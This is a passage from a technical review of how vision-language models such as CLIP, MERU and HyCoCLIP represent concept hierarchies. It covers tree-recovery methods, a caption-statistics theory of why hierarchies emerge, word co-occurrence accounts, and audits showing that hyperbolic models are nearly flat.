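
Standard methods can find the wrong differences. One of them, orthogonal matching pursuit, repeatedly picks the entry that best matches the unexplained part of the embedding, with either a positive or a negative sign. In the four-dimensional example, corgi is (2, 1, 1, 0). Once the method has picked animal, (0, 1, 1, 0) remains. Dog minus animal, corgi minus dog, and the negative of cat minus animal all match this equally well. The method could therefore choose the last two and reconstruct the embedding perfectly, but with an explanation that includes cat and omits dog. A search restricted to paths that start at the root cannot return this combination, because corgi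 is not below cat.

In experiments on real datasets, the restricted search improved precision (the share of recovered concepts that are correct) and recall (the share of correct concepts that the method recovers). Classification accuracy remained competitive with existing methods. With few training images, the method had higher accuracy and better concept recovery than all the interpretable methods in the comparison. It also recovered concepts better on datasets that came without a hierarchy, for which Nguyen, Ding and Vidal used an existing algorithm to construct one.

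This is stronger evidence that a known hierarchy is useful than that CLIP has one. The search takes the tree as input and can return only answers consistent with it. If the correct answer is always a path in the tree, excluding other answers will tend to raise precision even when the embeddings fit the tree only loosely.

### Building a tree from the embeddings alone

In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) set a harder task: they started with only the classes at the bottom of the tree and derived the rest from the embeddings. They studied 13 pretrained models from the CLIP, ALIGN, FLAVA and SigLIP families on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and ImageNet.

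The method first computes one vector, or centroid, for each class from its training images, text descriptions or both. It then repeatedly merges the two most similar classes or groups until only one group is left. The similarity of two groups is the average cosine similarity between their members. Each merge creates a parent whose vector is the average of its two children's vectors, rescaled to length 1.

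At this point the parents have no names. Schwalbe and colleagues take candidate names from WordNet and embed each with the text encoder, using its synonyms and definition. An algorithm then gives each parent a different name, keeping the total distance between parents and their names as small as possible. In the tree for SigLIP's image embeddings of CIFAR-10, bird and deer share a parent named "avifaunal", which means relating to the birds of a region.

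To judge whether a tree is plausible, the researchers compare it with three ontologies, which are large databases of concepts and their relations: SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. For each parent u in the tree, they look up the classes below it and find the most specific ontology concept ρ(u) that includes them all. If δ is the number of steps down the ontology from ρ(u) to ρ(v), the link from u to its child v scores

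S(u → v) = min(1, 1 / (0.5 δ))

or 0 if no such path exists. A link that skips one level still scores 1, and a link of four steps scores 0.5. The plausibility of the tree, which the paper calls hierarchical consistency, is the average over all links.

Taken literally, this formula is lenient. Suppose an ontology places dog and cat under animal, car and truck under vehicle, and both groups under entity. A tree that wrongly pairs dog with car and cat with truck would still get a perfect score. The most specific concept that covers either pair is entity, which is two steps above each class, so every link scores 1. Paths are longer in a deeper ontology, so a wrong grouping would lower the score there, but rarely to zero. The paper's example gives 0 to a link from canine to equine, which would make more sense if the formula compared the assigned names. For SUMO, the averages of all 13 models lie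 between 0.863 and 0.887. It is hard to say whether that is good without the score of a random tree.

### Classifying images with the tree

Schwalbe and colleagues also used each tree to classify images. Ordinary zero-shot classification compares an image with all classes at once. Tree traversal starts at the root and repeatedly moves to whichever child is more similar to the image until it reaches a class. The two methods can disagree. For example, an image of an unusual dog may be closer to the centroid for dogs than to that of any other class, but traversal can't reach the dog class if it chooses the wrong branch higher up.

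The researchers call a tree faithful if it preserves the model's direct accuracy. They measure faithfulness as the accuracy of tree traversal divided by the accuracy of direct classification. The table gives averages over all models and the three kinds of centroid.

| Dataset | Classes | Maximum depth of tree | Direct accuracy | Tree accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.3 | 86.6% | 82% | 94.2% |
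| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20.7 | 63% | 35% | 55% |
| CUB | 200 | 25.0 | 49% | 22% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 51 | 67.5% | 18% | 26% |

Faithfulness falls from 94.2% with ten classes to 26% with a thousand. On ImageNet, it is 38.4% when the centroids come from images and 5.6% when they come from text.

Part of the decline occurs because the trees are unbalanced. A balanced binary tree needs only ten levels for 1,000 classes, but these trees had an average maximum depth of 51. If each choice were correct 98% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step path would be correct 82% of the time and a fifty-step path only 36%. Low faithfulness means that this tree poorly describes how the model classifies images, but it doesn't prove that the embeddings lack a hierarchy.

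A walk can also stop early. At each parent, Schwalbe and colleagues set a similarity threshold at the 1st percentile of values from the training images. If neither child reaches the threshold, the method returns the parent, for example "vehicle" instead of a guess between two kinds of vehicle. On ImageNet with image centroids, stopping early reduced the normalised distance between the answer and the last correct point on the path from 0.227 to 0.178, but on CIFAR-10 it made little difference.

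However, early stopping did not bring answers closer to the correct ImageNet class in SUMO, a human ontology. The average distance was 4.4 steps with early stopping and 4.0 without, a difference the paper does not consider significant. Early stopping limits how far a walk continues after a mistake, but the more general answer is only as sensible as the tree's grouping.

### Accuracy and plausibility

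Classification with image centroids was 74% accurate on average, compared with 52% for text centroids. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that image encoders are better at telling classes apart. But the comparison favours images, because their centroids come from labelled training photographs and lie on the same side of the modality gap as the test photographs.

Trees from text were slightly more plausible than trees from images, by an average of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is statistically significant and comes from the three general datasets. On the bird photographs of CUB, the image trees scored higher against Yago (0.871 versus 0.824) and OpenCyc, but lower against SUMO.

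The trees differ much more than one would expect from these scores. Schwalbe and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions and label changes needed to turn a model's image tree into its text tree, and divided by the number needed to delete one tree and build the other from scratch. This ratio was between 0.56 and 0.65 for every model, while two random trees with a hundred or more classes score about 0.5. By this measure, a model's two encoders group the classes no more similarly than chance would predict. The two trees can still have similar plausibility scores, which is another reason to treat those scores with caution.

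Across 156 combinations of model, dataset and centroid type, higher accuracy tended to go with lower plausibility. The correlation was −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for Yago and −0.22 for OpenCyc. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between telling classes apart and arranging them the way people do.

The differences between datasets could produce much of this correlation. CIFAR-10 is easy to classify and its trees score about 0.8 against SUMO. CUB is hard to classify, but all its classes are birds and its trees score about 0.97. Pooling the two yields a negative correlation even if no model has to trade accuracy for plausibility. There is little sign of such a trade-off across models. The higher-resolution SigLIP model had the highest average accuracy, 80%, and also the highest plausibility scores for SUMO and Yago. For Yago, a second plausibility measure in the paper's appendix correlates positively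 with accuracy, at 0.39. The paper's attempt to push embeddings towards a chosen tree reduced accuracy somewhat, but this is a different kind of evidence because it involves changing the model's output.

### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

Nguyen, Ding and colleagues find that CLIP's image embeddings fit WordNet with few violations, while Schwalbe and colleagues obtain trees that put birds with deer. Both represent a parent by an average of what lies below it, but they choose the members differently. The HAS study takes the mammal classes from WordNet and averages them, so the average is close to those classes partly by construction. The clustering method has to group the mammals from similarities alone.

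Embeddings can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose four classes lie on a circle, with deer at 0°, dolphin at 40°, shark at 50° and goldfish at 90°. The average of the two mammals is at 20°, which is 20° from each of them and 30° from the nearest fish. The average of the two fish is at 70°, which is also 20° from each of them and 30° from the nearest mammal. HAS therefore holds with no violations. But clustering merges dolphin and shark first because they are the most similar, and no later step can separate them, so the resulting tree has no group for mammals or for fish.

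The clustered tree also disagrees with WordNet partly because each of its parents must have exactly two children. Such a tree has 999 parents for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, while the WordNet tree has fewer than 400. Most of the parents that clustering creates therefore have no counterpart in WordNet, even if the larger groups are right.

The HAS test starts from WordNet's categories, and its result is evidence that CLIP places their members closer together than the members of arbitrary categories. It doesn't show that WordNet is the best description of the embeddings, because the test compares WordNet with shuffled trees and not with sensible alternatives. A tree that sorts animals by habitat, with dolphins next to sharks, might do just as well. The clustering result is evidence that similarity between classes is not enough to recover a human taxonomy, and that a grouping found in a model's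 image embeddings may not exist in its text embeddings.

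## Why would a hierarchy arise without being taught?

CLIP's text encoder places related concepts together only after training, although its loss has no term for which concept includes which. Captions are a likely source of this hierarchy. People may describe a photograph of a labrador as "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so the word "dog" accompanies pictures of many breeds, while "labrador" accompanies pictures of only one. Nguyen and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of CLIP, that this pattern can copy a hierarchy from image embeddings to text embeddings.

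### The word "dog" and the average dog

The simplified model has no text encoder. The image embeddings z_j are fixed, and training can place the text vector a_k of each concept k anywhere. Each image belongs to a class at the bottom of the tree and has one caption, which names either that class or one of its ancestors. Training minimises a contrastive loss plus an L2 regularisation penalty, (λ/2) Σ_k ‖a_k‖², which stops the text vectors from growing without limit. CLIP instead rescales every vector to length 1, which is harder to analyse.

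Suppose there are four classes with these average image embeddings, or prototypes:

| Class | Prototype |
|---|---|
| corgi | (3, 1) |
| labrador | (3, −1) |
| car | (−3, 1) |
| truck | (−3, −1) |

If "dog" is the caption of equally many corgi and labrador photographs, the average of their image vectors is (3, 0). The loss pulls the text vector for "dog" towards this average and away from the average of all photographs, which is (0, 0) here, so the text vector points along (3, 0). Similarly, "corgi" points along (3, 1) and "car" along (−3, 1). The cosine of "dog" is 0.949 with "corgi" and −0.949 with "car", although no caption contains more than one of these words.

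### Solving for the text vectors

Nguyen and colleagues begin with a linear contrastive loss, which uses plain averages where CLIP's loss has exponentials. For M concepts and N images, with c_j as the caption of image j, they minimise

−½ Σ_j [ 2 a_{c_j} · z_j − 1/(M−1) Σ_{k≠c_j} a_k · z_j − 1/(N−1) Σ_{j'≠j} a_{c_j} · z_{j'} ] + (λ/2) Σ_k ‖a_k‖²

The first term in the brackets rewards similarity between an image and its own caption. The other two penalise the image's average similarity to other concepts and the caption's average similarity to other images.

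Every product a_k · z_j appears in this sum with a fixed coefficient. If N_k images have caption k, collecting the terms gives

−Σ_k Σ_j B_kj a_k · z_j + (λ/2) Σ_k ‖a_k‖²

B_kj = 1 − (N_k − 1)/(2(N−1)) if image j has caption k

B_kj = −1/(2(M−1)) − N_k/(2(N−1)) otherwise

The derivative with respect to a_k is λa_k − Σ_j B_kj z_j. Setting it to zero gives the only minimum:

a_k = (1/λ) Σ_j B_kj z_j

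B_kj takes only two values for a given concept, so the sum depends on two averages: z̄_k, over the images with caption k, and z̄, over all images. Rearranging gives

a_k = (κN_k/λ) (z̄_k − ξ_k z̄)

κ = 1 + 1/(2(M−1)) + 1/(2(N−1))

ξ_k = N [1/(2(M−1)) + N_k/(2(N−1))] / (κN_k)

For large M and N, κ is close to 1 and ξ_k is close to ½ + N/(2MN_k). A concept with the average number of captions, N/M, therefore has about one copy of z̄ subtracted, and a rarer concept has more. For ImageNet's tree, ξ_k ranges from 0.50 to 8.54.

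Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this subtraction could help explain the modality gap, because it moves text vectors away from the average image, but they offer this only as a remark.

Suppose each class in the example has three identical photographs, one captioned "entity", one captioned "dog" or "vehicle", and one captioned with the class name. Then N is 12, M is 7 and κ is 1.13. Since z̄ is zero, the text vector for "dog" is (6.77, 0)/λ and the one for "corgi" is (3.39, 1.13)/λ. Their directions match those of the image prototypes, but the "dog" vector is about twice as long because "dog" is the caption of twice as many photographs.

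These lengths break hierarchical orthogonality. Corgi minus dog is (0, 1) for the image prototypes, which is orthogonal to dog, but (−3.39, 1.13)/λ for the text vectors, which is not. The mechanism can therefore transfer HAS, which depends only on angles, without transferring the orthogonality that makes difference vectors attractive for steering.

### How much of the order reaches the text

The proof needs three assumptions about the data. Images vary around their class prototype by independent random noise, each concept's captions come equally from all the classes below it, and each general prototype is exactly the average of the class prototypes below it. Apart from its length, the text vector for concept k is then the image prototype μ_k, displaced by a multiple of the root prototype and by averaged noise. With probability at least 1 − ε, no displacement is longer than

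D = ξ_max ‖μ_root‖ + Cσ [ √((d + log(M−1) + log(4/ε))/N_min) + ξ_max √((d + log(4/ε))/N) ]

Here σ measures the noise, d is the number of dimensions, N_min is the smallest number of captions for any concept below the root, ξ_max is the largest ξ_k, and C is a constant. More captions per concept shrink the noise terms but don't remove the first term.

Let ρ be the length of the shortest prototype below the root. If D < ρ/4, then for every concept u between the root and the classes,

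HAS-Viol_text(u) ≤ HAS-Viol_image(u, τ), with τ = 8D/ρ

The right-hand side is the percentage of off-branch concepts that violate HAS among the images or come within τ of doing so. The factor of 8 comes from three doublings. Moving a vector by D changes the unit vector in its direction by at most 2D/ρ. A cosine depends on two unit vectors, so it changes by at most 4D/ρ. HAS compares two cosines, so the gap between them changes by at most 8D/ρ.

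In the example, the gap is 0.949 − (−0.949) = 1.897 and ρ is 3, so, by the theorem, the text vectors satisfy HAS as long as D is below 0.71. The limit on displacement would be much lower if the gaps between neighbouring branches were smaller.

### What changes with CLIP's own loss

CLIP's loss, known as InfoNCE, weights the other captions and images by how well they match. Its minimum satisfies

a_k = (1/λ) [ N_k z̄_k − ½ Σ_j q_kj z_j − ½ N_k Σ_j r_kj z_j ]

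where q_kj is the probability of caption k given image j, and r_kj is the probability of image j given caption k. Both depend on the text vectors, so the equation has no closed-form solution. But a large λ makes the text vectors so short that all the scores are close to zero. Then q_kj approaches 1/M, r_kj approaches 1/N, and

a_k ≈ (N_k/λ) [ z̄_k − (½ + N/(2MN_k)) z̄ ]

This has nearly the same form as the linear solution. The theorem for InfoNCE requires a sufficiently large λ and D < ρ/8, and it doubles τ to 16D/ρ to allow for approximation error.

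CLIP is far from this regime. At a temperature of 1/100, its scores can range from −100 to 100, so the probabilities can be very uneven. The subtracted terms then depend mostly on the images that fit a caption best. For the caption "dog", these include photographs captioned "corgi", which the loss treats as wrong matches. The proof does not show that the hierarchy still arises when parent and child captions compete in this way.

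Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried smaller values of λ on an artificial tree with 243 classes, 364 concepts and 150 images per class. At λ = 0.001, the text vectors had no HAS violations, although they did not yet point exactly along the image prototypes. Violations rose to 0.06% at λ = 0.0001 and 1.76% at λ = 0.00001. Another run used a longer root prototype, which missed the theorem's condition by a factor of 161, and violations still disappeared at λ = 0.001.

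The theorem is therefore more conservative than necessary, at least for this tree. But the image prototypes came from a construction that satisfies HAS exactly, and the noise in the main experiment was tiny. The experiment also used a temperature of 1 and text vectors of varying length.

### Real images and shuffled captions

The theorem gives no guarantee for real images. Nguyen and colleagues calculated D for the ImageNet prototypes of three image encoders, and the required inequality failed for each. The resulting τ was greater than 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines, so the bound ruled nothing out.

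They could still compute the text vectors from the linear formula. They also repeated the calculation after shuffling the general captions among the images, which keeps each caption's frequency but breaks its link to the right pictures. The table gives average HAS violations.

| Fixed image encoder | Images | Text, correct captions | Text, shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 25.55% | 27.11% | 61.63% |
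| OpenAI's CLIP | 2.95% | 9.58% | 54.06% |
| OpenCLIP | 2.42% | 8.35% | 54.17% |

Most of the order carries over to the text, but the violation percentage more than triples for the two trained encoders. Some of these violations come from the images. With OpenAI's encoder, 79% of the concept pairs that violate HAS in the images also violate it in the text, compared with 9.2% of all pairs. The rest arise in the transfer. The bound is loose because it allows every vector to move in the worst direction, but subtracting z̄ moves them all along the same line, so many of the changes cancel.

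In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues removed the two most artificial assumptions, fixed images and free text vectors, by training both encoders of a small CLIP model from scratch on ImageNet for 32 epochs. They trained one version with captions drawn from the class and its ancestors, another with only class names, and a third with general captions shuffled among images. From the first epoch onwards, the text embeddings had the fewest violations with the correct mixture of general and specific captions. Violations fell less with class names alone and remained high with shuffled captions.

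This is the best evidence for the mechanism because it uses real encoders and CLIP's own loss, but the captions were artificial. Each caption named one concept in a standard phrase. In the favourable version, every level of WordNet was equally likely for a given image, whereas people would call a photograph "dog" far more often than "mammal" or "carnivore".

Uneven captions add to the displacement D. If three quarters of the "dog" captions in the example belonged to labradors, "dog" would point along (3, −0.5), which is still much closer to corgi than to car. Missing captions are more serious because, in the simplified model, all concepts that never appear as captions receive the same text vector. HAS then fails if one of these lies below a given concept and another lies in a different branch. A real text encoder can do better because it processes words and can relate an unseen phrase to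 familiar ones.

The mechanism also applies to groupings other than WordNet's. "Pet" would move towards the average of dogs, cats and goldfish, just as "fish" would move towards the average of goldfish and sharks. Captions can produce several overlapping groupings, and the theorem describes a single tree only because it assumes the captions follow one.

### What the order in raw pixels can explain

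Photographs are partly ordered before any training. In the first row of the table, the text vectors become almost as well ordered as the images even with an untrained image encoder. This suggests that training could use the photographs' order to form a rough hierarchy in the text before the image encoder improves.

Training also strengthens the order among CLIP's image embeddings, which an explanation based on fixed images cannot account for. The image embeddings must move during training, and captions probably influence how. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved the training of a small linear network exactly and found that the final alignment of its concept directions depends on the geometry of both its inputs and its targets. Their network learns two independent concepts, shape and colour, so the result is only an analogy, but it suggests that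 the outcome in CLIP would depend on both the pixels and the captions.

Nguyen and colleagues solved for the text vectors under the linear loss, then held them fixed and solved for the image vectors. All images with the same caption then receive the same embedding, which averages out much of their random variation.

In the example, the corgi photograph captioned "corgi" moves to (3, 1), the one captioned "dog" to (6, 0) and the one captioned "entity" to (0, 0), up to a common scale. Their average is (3, 1/3), and the average for labradors is (3, −1/3). The angle between the two breeds shrinks from 36.9° to 12.7°, while dogs and vehicles still point in opposite directions. General captions can therefore bring the members of a category closer together.

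The calculation exaggerates the effect because a real encoder receives only the picture, so it cannot separate three identical photographs by their captions. The calculation also covers only one update. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain how the two encoders affect each other over a whole training run, or why raw photographs follow a taxonomy.

### A hierarchy from words alone

Images are not necessary for a hierarchy to appear in word vectors. Nava and Wyart explain it by how often words occur near each other in text. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together and P_i is the frequency of word i, they define

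M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

This is positive when two words occur together more often than their frequencies predict. The word-embedding method word2vec approximately factorises such a matrix, so that the dot product of two word vectors is close to M_ij. Nava and Wyart found that M_ij falls, on average, as the distance between two words in WordNet grows. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted the curve

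M_ij = 1.967 exp(−1.235 × number of links between i and j)

so that each additional link reduces the value by about 71%.

They then studied the principal components of the word vectors, the directions of greatest variation, ranked by size. In a regular binary tree, swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances unchanged, so each component can be chosen either to vary only with depth or to contrast the two branches below one word. Nava and Wyart prove that if M_ij is also positive and always decreases with distance, the largest component varies with depth, and the main contrast at a higher branching point is at least as large as the one at a lower point.

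Their curve can be applied to a hierarchy with organism at the top, animal and plant below it, and bird, fish, tree and flower at the bottom. The largest component, with a variance of 3.47, has the same sign for all seven words. The second, with a variance of 2.71, separates the animal branch from the plant branch. The next two, each with a variance of 1.80, separate bird from fish and tree from flower. A model that kept only the first two components would distinguish animal from plant but not bird from fish.

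Nava and Wyart report that word2vec embeddings and the output word vectors of the language model Gemma 2B both follow this order across many subtrees sampled from WordNet. They excluded ambiguous words and used perfectly binary trees, mostly with three levels below the top word, so they tested unusually tidy parts of the vocabulary. Their theory starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur together. It predicts the resulting geometry but doesn't explain why people write this way.

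### Where the two accounts agree and differ

One account derives a hierarchy from ordinary statistics of image-caption pairs, and the other from those of word pairs. Both assume that the data contain a tree, though neither training objective does. Both also weaken the inference from how embeddings are arranged to what the model does with them. Nava and Wyart, for instance, argue that word statistics can produce approximately orthogonal concept directions without any special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

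However, the two accounts predict different geometries. In the caption account, a general concept lies near the average of its descendants, and HAS follows if the images have clear enough gaps. In the idealised word account, similarity depends only on the number of links between concepts. If owl is added below bird, animal is two links from both owl and plant, so the cosines are equal and HAS fails. A kind of owl, one level further down, would be less similar to animal than plant is. Coarse-to-fine components can therefore exist without HAS.

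The word account also predicts only some of the right angles that Park and colleagues report. In the idealised tree, bird minus fish is orthogonal to animal, but bird minus animal has a cosine of −0.60 with animal. This doesn't contradict their measurements, because they estimated each concept from many words after whitening, while the calculation here uses single-word vectors.

Word co-occurrence and shared images can each produce a hierarchy without the other. Word2vec never processes an image, and the small CLIP model learned its hierarchy from captions that each named a single concept. CLIP's web captions provide both kinds of evidence, since a caption that mentions a tree and a plant ties both words to the same picture. Researchers could separate the two causes by training CLIP on captions that keep each concept's images but change which concept words appear together.

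## Can a model be trained or adjusted to have a clearer hierarchy?

CLIP's loss doesn't explicitly order concepts from general to specific, so any such order in its embeddings depends on the captions. Researchers have tried to make the hierarchy clearer by adding it to the training loss, mostly with embeddings in hyperbolic space, or by adjusting the embeddings of a finished model. Several models trained with a hierarchy in the loss match or beat CLIP on standard tests, but there is much less evidence that they use hyperbolic geometry to represent that hierarchy.

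### An order built into the coordinates

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot express that dog is below animal and not the other way round. Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, replaced it with an asymmetric penalty. Their vectors have no negative coordinates, and a specific concept x lies below a general concept y if every coordinate of x is at least as large as that of y. The penalty measures how far a pair is from this condition:

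E(x, y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖²

The origin is above everything else, so it represents the most general concept. In the earlier four-dimensional example, dog at (2, 1, 0, 0) lies below animal at (2, 0, 0, 0), so the penalty is 0. Swapping the two gives a penalty of 1.

Vendrov and colleagues first trained on WordNet alone, which has 838,073 pairs of a concept and one of its direct or indirect hypernyms. They learned a 50-number vector for each of 82,192 concepts and tested whether these vectors could distinguish 4,000 withheld pairs from pairs with one concept replaced at random. The accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 84.2% for the same method with cosine distance and 88.2% for a rule that only chains known links, without learning.

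They then trained on 113,287 photographs from the COCO dataset, each with at least five captions, and treated every caption as more general than its image. In a search among 1,000 test images and their captions, the top result was correct for 46.7% of images, only slightly more than the 45.4% with cosine distance, which imposes no order. When they instead treated images as more general than captions, this fell to 11.2%.

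For this search, Vendrov and colleagues rescaled all vectors to length 1. Two different vectors of equal length can never satisfy the order exactly, because the lower one must be longer. Exact hierarchical orthogonality is impossible in CLIP for the same reason. Later models avoid this problem by letting vector length vary.

### Why trees fit hyperbolic space

The number of concepts in a tree grows exponentially with depth. If every concept has three children, there are 59,049 concepts at the tenth level. If we draw this tree on a flat plane with the root in the centre and each level one unit further out, the tenth level lies on a circle with a circumference of 2π × 10, or about 63. Neighbouring concepts on that circle are only about 0.001 apart, even if they belong to different branches.

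Hyperbolic space has negative curvature, so it expands faster than flat space as one moves away from any point. In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2π sinh(r), which grows roughly like e^r. At radius 10, the circumference is about 69,000, enough to give every concept more than one unit of it. General concepts can sit near the centre, close to many others, while specific ones sit far out and far from each other.

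This argument is strongest when there are few dimensions. In Euclidean space, the volume of a ball of radius r grows like r^n, where n is the number of dimensions, which leaves plenty of room when n is 512. WordNet's tree needs only 38 dimensions to meet the bound that Nguyen, Ding and Vidal derived for Euclidean space.

Desai, Nickel and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations*, introduced MERU, the first large image-text model of this kind. It has the same two encoders as CLIP. Instead of rescaling an encoder's output v to length 1, MERU maps it to a point x in a hyperbolic space of curvature −c:

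x = v · sinh(√c ‖v‖) / (√c ‖v‖)

Each point has one further coordinate, x_t = √(1/c + ‖x‖²), which follows from the others. The distance between two points is

d(x, y) = arcosh(s) / √c, with s = c (x_t y_t − x · y)

MERU's contrastive loss uses the negative of this distance where CLIP's uses cosine similarity. MERU also learns c during training, starting from 1 and keeping it between 0.1 and 10. As c approaches 0, the space becomes flat.

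### The entailment-cone loss

The contrastive loss alone doesn't determine which of two matching points is more general. MERU therefore attaches an entailment cone to each caption x. The cone opens away from the origin, and its half-aperture, the angle between its axis and its edge, is

aper(x) = arcsin(2K / (√c ‖x‖)), with K = 0.1

Captions near the origin have wide cones and captions further out have narrow ones. With c = 1, the half-aperture is 23.6° for a caption of length 0.5 and 11.5° for one of length 1. The model then computes a hyperbolic version of Alper and Averbuch-Elor's exterior angle, with the origin as the root, the caption x as the general item and the image y as the specific one:

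ext(x, y) = arccos((y_t − x_t s) / (‖x‖ √(s² − 1)))

The loss is the amount by which this angle exceeds the half-aperture:

L_entail(x, y) = max(0, ext(x, y) − aper(x))

An image inside its caption's cone adds nothing to the loss, and one outside adds more the further it is from the edge. Training can reduce the loss by moving the image, by moving the caption towards the origin, which widens its cone, or by lowering c, which widens all the cones.

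### From MERU to HyCoCLIP

Desai and colleagues trained MERU on RedCaps, a public dataset of 12 million image-text pairs, and added the entailment loss to the contrastive loss with a weight of 0.2. They trained CLIP models on the same data for comparison. MERU matched or outperformed CLIP on 13 of 16 image classification datasets. On ImageNet, the largest MERU model reached 38.8% accuracy and the largest CLIP model 38.4%. The gap was wider when the embeddings had only 64 dimensions, with MERU at 32.3% and CLIP at 30.2%, as expected from the argument about room in hyperbolic space.

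MERU learns only that a caption is more general than its own image, so any order among animal, dog and corgi has to emerge indirectly. Desai and colleagues report that removing the entailment loss made little difference to performance. Retrieval did stay the same or improve, but the largest model's ImageNet accuracy fell substantially, from 38.8% to 33.8%.

Pal, van Spengler and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, added a second kind of order in a model called HyCoCLIP. They trained it on GRIT, a dataset of 20.5 million image-text pairs with 35.9 million boxes. Each box marks a region of an image and has a short phrase from the caption, such as "a glass carafe" in a photograph of a garden table. HyCoCLIP treats the region as more general than the whole image, because the same object could appear in many scenes. It applies the cone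 loss to four relations:

- from a caption to its image
- from a phrase to its region
- from a region to the whole image
- from a phrase to the whole caption

Pal and colleagues also multiply the half-aperture by a factor η, so the loss becomes max(0, ext − η · aper). Setting η below 1 pulls points well inside the cone, while setting it above 1 allows points slightly outside it.

HyCoCLIP reached 45.8% on ImageNet, compared with 40.1% for MERU and 40.6% for CLIP trained on the same image-text pairs. Adding the boxes to CLIP and MERU as ordinary extra training pairs did not produce this improvement in the smaller models Pal and colleagues tested. So the gain depends on how HyCoCLIP uses the boxes, not just having more data.

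Pal and colleagues also report that HyCoCLIP represents the hierarchy of class labels better. The average WordNet distance between the predicted and the correct class was 3.17, against 3.63 for MERU and 3.60 for CLIP. Most of this improvement comes from HyCoCLIP making fewer mistakes, since a correct answer has a distance of zero. Dividing each average by the share of wrong answers gives about 5.8 per mistake for HyCoCLIP and 6.1 for both of the others, so its wrong answers were only slightly closer to the correct class.

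The relation between a region and its image is also not an is-a relation. Training on boxes can link a carafe to the garden scene around it, but the model doesn't learn from this that a carafe is a container.

### Travelling to the root

Traversal provides the most vivid evidence for a hierarchy in these models. Desai and colleagues moved the embedding of a photograph to the origin in 50 equal steps and looked up the nearest caption at each step. For a photograph of a cat, MERU returned a full description of a Bengal cat beside some wheatgrass, then "bengal", "cat" and "domestic", and finally the root. CLIP has no natural root, so they used the rescaled average of all its training embeddings as its root. For the same photograph, CLIP returned only the full description before reaching the root.

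Desai and colleagues published traversals for 60 photographs, and Pal and colleagues published similar examples for HyCoCLIP. Readers have to judge for themselves whether each sequence becomes more general.

Sequences like these can also arise without a hierarchy. In nearly flat space, the squared distance from a shrunken query tq to a caption y is

‖tq − y‖² = t²‖q‖² − 2t (q · y) + ‖y‖²

As t approaches 0, only the length of y matters, so every path ends at the captions with the shortest vectors, whatever the photograph shows. In MERU, "day" is the last caption before the root on the paths from the Brooklyn Bridge, the Taj Mahal and the Sydney Opera House. Desai and colleagues interpret "day" as a general concept that covers many daylight photographs, but the paths would also end this way if "day" had a short vector for some other reason.

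In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) tested traversal quantitatively. They started from concepts in ImageNet's part of WordNet, moved towards the origin and checked whether the models retrieved each concept's ancestors in the right order. Before testing four models, they set a low threshold for detectable order and a high one for order strong enough to use. When the only candidates were the concept's own ancestors, all four models passed the low threshold and none passed the high one. When the candidates included the whole hierarchy, only the small version of MERU passed even the low threshold. At the worst step, a single wrong concept was retrieved on 86.5% to 99.0% of the paths, depending on the model.

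The models therefore contain some order within a branch, but a user who doesn't already know the branch can't find that order by moving to the root.

### The space is almost flat

Kim and colleagues also examined whether the trained models use hyperbolic geometry at all. They audited seven published models from the MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP families, and retrained all three on the 13.1 million image-text pairs from GRIT that were still online. PHyCLIP, a 2026 model by Yoshikawa and Matsubara, combines 64 separate hyperbolic spaces.

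The curvature alone does not determine how hyperbolic an embedding's surroundings are. A strongly curved space looks flat close to the origin, just as a small area of the Earth's surface does. What matters is the product u = √c ‖x‖. The factor by which distances at that point are stretched, compared with flat space, is

H(u) = u / arsinh(u)

The stretch is 10% when u is about 0.84 and 13.5% when u is 1. In the published models, c had fallen to its lower limit of 0.1, and the largest u that Kim and colleagues found for any image was 0.37, where the stretch is only 2.2%. A theory based on exponentially growing space therefore can't explain much of what these models do.

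The limit on c does not seem to have caused this, because lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 did not make the retrained models more hyperbolic. In HyCoCLIP, c fell to about 0.009 while the vectors became three times as long, so u barely changed. Retrieval on COCO improved by about 1.0 percentage point for images and 1.6 for captions. ImageNet accuracy fell by about 0.35 points, which is close to the variation between training runs.

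### Cones that open all the way

The half-aperture reaches 90° at u = 2K = 0.2, and the software keeps it at 90° for anything closer to the origin. Almost all captions in the trained models lie within this limit. The table shows results for the medium-sized version of each model on 256 samples from GRIT. A violation means the second item lies outside the first item's cone.

| Model | Captions with fully open cones | Violations, caption to image | Violations, image to caption |
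|---|---|---|---|
| MERU, published | 98.0% | 64.8% | 100% |
| HyCoCLIP, published | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| PHyCLIP, published | 99.4% | 8.5% | 100% |
| MERU, retrained | 99.2–99.6% | 2.7–3.1% | 100% |
| HyCoCLIP, retrained | 100% | 0–0.4% | 100% |
| PHyCLIP, retrained | 99.7% | 9.1–9.5% | 100% |

The published MERU has many violations partly because it was trained on RedCaps but tested on GRIT. The cones were meant to be narrow for specific captions and wide for general ones. The other models instead put a cone of 90° around every caption, so their low violation rates don't show that they distinguish specific captions from general ones.

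Kim and colleagues slightly overstate when they call the remaining constraint nearly trivial, because a fully open cone still excludes half of the space. In nearly flat space, the constraint is (y − x) · x ≥ 0, so a child that satisfies hierarchical orthogonality exactly would lie on the cone's edge. For caption and image embeddings of average length in HyCoCLIP, the constraint holds if the angle between them is below about 53°. In most comparisons, matching pairs satisfied it more often than shuffled pairs, by 24 to 97 percentage points. This gap is not evidence that the model has learned whether the caption or the image is more general, because the contrastive loss already brings each caption close to its own image.

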